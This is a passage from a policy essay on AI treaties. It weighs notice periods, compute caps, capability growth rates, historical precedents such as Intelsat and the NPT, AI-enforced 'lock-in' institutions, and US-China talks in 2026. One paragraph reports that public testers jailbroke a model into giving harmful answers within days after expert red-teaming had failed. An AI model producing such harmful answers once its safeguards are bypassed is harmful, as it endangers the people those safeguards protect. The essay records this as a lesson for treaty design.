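Preparedness, meaning progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope, does best on the standard Finke considers most important, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limits, but governments might weigh unemployment against human extinction differently from the council, and resent being overruled. A narrower technical test would be easier to apply, but passing it may mean little. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful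 answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits because of a safeguard that soon failed.

Finke therefore recommends none of these tests and leaves the choice to the new organisation. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study damage to the ozone layer. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed on which chemicals to cut. AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, so an AI agreement would have to impose limits from the first day and could leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

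Like the NPT's first 25 years, this would give states a trial period. The ending would be riskier, because under Finke's main proposal the parties must agree to continue, while the NPT needed only a majority. A government that wants to end the limits would only have to refuse. As a remedy, Finke suggests naming in advance a smaller group of states whose agreement would be enough to move to the next stage.

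### Four months' notice

Finke bases his notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a system at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The notice period should be short enough for a member to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but Finke uses a shorter figure of around four months, the time a company took to complete one frontier data centre.

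This reasoning sets an upper limit on the notice period from the point of view of the state that wants to leave. If both sides need equally long to train a new system once they are free to start, the member keeps up as long as

notice period ≤ construction time − time taken to notice the construction

A four-month notice period is right only if the member detects the outsider's site on the first day. If detection takes two months, the notice period can be at most two months for the fastest site, or ten for a gigawatt site. Four months may also be too short, because the outsider in this example only reaches the treaty's limit, where the members already are, so they could tolerate a longer notice period without falling behind.

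The states that stay in the agreement, by contrast, want as much warning as possible before a powerful member starts training larger systems, and they may get none from the time it takes to build data centres. Finke's cap applies to training runs, so a member could fill its data centres with chips while still complying, give four months' notice, and begin a much larger run on the day it left. The others would have only those four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its exit, and two great powers watching each other would probably want longer.

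Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. A state that gives notice of withdrawal must spend the next 12 months removing these chips and its chip-making equipment from its territory, or making them permanently unusable, while the other members supervise. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the draft allows the remaining members to sabotage or even bomb the facilities as a last resort.

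This would probably work better against a small state than a great power. A government that leaves because it fears a rival is unlikely to hand over its best means of competing with that rival, and may prefer to break the agreement openly or in secret. The remaining members would then have to decide whether to attack data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. The draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. It suggests stronger measures that drafters could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or putting important data centres in third countries. These would bring the agreement closer to enforcing itself, but both governments would have to trust the hardware before accepting it.

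### Fifteen doublings in five years

Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is shorter than the interval between NPT review conferences.

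One measure of the pace is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The table shows how it would grow if that rate continued, starting from one working day and counting 250 working days in a year.

| Span | Doublings | Length of task at the end |
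|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke's notice period) | 1 | 2 days |
| 12 months (Scher and colleagues' notice period) | 3 | 8 days |
| 3 years (Scher and colleagues' review interval) | 9 | 2 years |
| 5 years (Finke's initial term) | 15 | 131 years |

The last row extrapolates well beyond anything researchers have measured, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). At that pace, five years contain fewer than nine doublings, and the one-day task grows to about a year and a half of work. Even at that pace, five-year terms would come to cover systems very different from the ones the negotiators knew.

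A cap on computing power would slow this trend but not stop it, because developers also find better methods and better data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Suppose that without a treaty the largest training runs would also grow fourfold a year. The two together are worth a twelvefold increase in computing each year, and a cap would reduce this to threefold. If the length of tasks keeps the same relationship to this combined figure, progress slows by a factor of

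log 12 / log 3 ≈ 2.3

and the doubling time lengthens from four months to about nine. Five years would then contain between six and seven doublings, and the day's task would grow to about 100 days.

The real effect could be larger, because researchers test new methods on large computers and a cap might slow the improvement in methods too. It could also be smaller, because developers can improve results by giving a finished system more computing time for each problem, which a cap on training does not prevent.

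With the same threefold yearly fall, a review every three years seems too slow. By the first review, a given ability would need 27 times less computing, so less than one H100 chip could do what 16 did when the agreement began. The distinction between monitored and unmonitored chips would have lost most of its meaning, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about ordinary home computers. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, which they admit is normally a bad idea. A single invention can also speed up the fall. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' progress at once.

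The draft partly solves the problem by separating technical changes from political ones. A technical body would test new AI models and could change the detailed definitions between conferences, subject to the executive council's veto. The Washington naval treaty, by comparison, provided for a conference on new technology after eight years. Under the draft, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council ordered an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

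Drafters could go further and make the thresholds fall automatically, for example by two thirds each year, unless the parties decided otherwise. The thresholds would then keep up with average progress even if negotiators were deadlocked, but not with a sudden invention.

### A pause that never ends, or ends badly

Critics of a long halt worry that it would become permanent. Advanced AI might cure diseases or make poor countries rich, and each year of delay would postpone those benefits. The draft by Scher and colleagues lists conditions that might justify lifting the limits, including several years of success in the safety field, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project. But every member of the executive council would have to consent, and a government that was behind in AI could refuse just to keep its rival from pulling ahead. CoCom had a milder version of this problem,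 since a single government could keep an obsolete item on the list.

Security agreements of unlimited duration have often ended within a few decades, which is some reassurance on this point. That history also supports a different objection to long halts, that conditions may change too much in 30 years for any pause to hold. Between 1985 and 2015, the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact and CoCom all disappeared. If an AI agreement collapsed after 20 years, more states than today might have the chips and knowledge to compete, and they might all start at once.

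People who find this persuasive tend to prefer a controlled slowdown that begins while only a few companies and governments are at the frontier. They would keep developing somewhat more capable systems under close supervision and use those systems to speed up safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do this work may not be trustworthy and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

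This disagreement is more about AI than about treaties. If AI systems can safely do most of the research needed to control their successors, a decade might be enough and a longer halt would add risk. Otherwise, a decade would be too short even if every party kept the agreement. Nobody can settle this yet, so it matters what happens when a treaty's members fail to agree. The limits would then end under Finke's draft but continue under the other. Continuing them is better if racing too early would be much worse than waiting too long, but states may be more reluctant to sign such a treaty.

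### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a model for starting quickly and settling the difficult terms later. In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries signed an interim agreement. The American company Comsat managed the system and held about 61 per cent of the votes. The members promised to negotiate permanent terms and hoped to have them in force by 1970.

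Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. It limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes and provided for an international staff to take over from Comsat. The delay did little harm because the interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it, whereas START I expired 14 months before its successor was ready. Members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

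In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend Intelsat as a precedent for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. Intelsat's interim stage let the United States begin while it was far ahead in satellite technology, and gave its partners reason to expect a larger say later.

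The comparison with Intelsat is weaker for an agreement to limit AI. Intelsat's members gained telephone and television service by joining, while a cap would require states to give something up. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, so Intelsat is not evidence that rivals can share a technology. The United States also had far more bargaining power in satellites in 1964 than it has over China in AI. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. The most useful part of the Intelsat agreement for drafters is therefore probably its rule that the interim terms continue until they are replaced.

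### Institutions run by AI

All these estimates assume that people run the institutions. Orders have ended because new leaders wanted different things, and perhaps because those who remembered the last great war were gone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that AGI could remove these causes. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. These goals could include enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

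The argument has three steps. The first is that an institution could store its founders' intentions without loss. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters meant, but an AI system that understood the founders' intentions could answer questions about new situations. Digital error correction could keep copies of that system identical in many places.

Second, the institution could keep its staff loyal. If AI systems changed their goals as they learned, the institution could restart an original copy to judge difficult cases, or ask many systems and follow the majority. If each of 11 systems had a 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that six or more would be wrong is about 0.03 per cent. However, systems built in the same way may share the same flaw. The institution could also forbid any inquiry that might change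 its systems' values, but this would end progress in philosophy.

Third, an institution without military or economic rivals could defend itself. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building comparable weapons or a competing power, and it could survive natural disasters by spreading its resources widely. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual hazard rate of about one in ten million. The annual rate for the six great-power orders was 2 per cent, nearly 200,000 times higher.

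*AGI and Lock-in* describes what would be feasible, not what is likely. Somebody would first have to learn how to make AGI reliably pursue the intended goals. Most of the world's economic and military powers would then have to agree to create the institution and let it defend itself, which is harder than anything the members of the Concert or NATO agreed to. The argument therefore offers little help with a first agreement on AI. A treaty that stops states from building AGI also stops them from using AGI to enforce it, so it would have to survive its early decades without AGI, as past agreements did.

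If such institutions became possible, the worry would be that a treaty might last too long, rather than end too soon. A badly drafted naval treaty ended after 15 years, which limited the damage. With lock-in, people might never be able to correct a mistake in an institution's goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard this as a possible existential risk, though they add that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive in the long run. Before governments had AI systems enforce a treaty, they would need to decide who could change its terms and how.

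### US-China talks in late 2026

Diplomats have not yet begun to negotiate limits on advanced AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement, but the American text used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text referred to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

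The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

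Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that some elements of the technology needed careful handling, but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. According to Interfax, he also said the United States would not allow anything that might control or restrain the technology. That position would rule out a cap of the kind Finke or MIRI proposes for as long as Trump holds it.

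The day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A 2024 understanding between the two countries covered only nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance, and an outsider would probably struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it.

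Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage route to their treaty, and the talks so far match parts of the first two stages. The first includes a joint declaration by the two leaders and some information sharing. The second adds secure channels between officials, confidential yearly reports on the most powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel and on sharing test methods, but have not announced any reports or advance notices. Limits and inspections would come only in the third and fourth stages.

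Disputes over advanced chips and export controls continued through the Shenzhen meeting. The US-China trade truce was due to run only until 10 January 2027, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so even if they had signed Finke's five-year agreement that day, it would have had to survive at least one change of American president.
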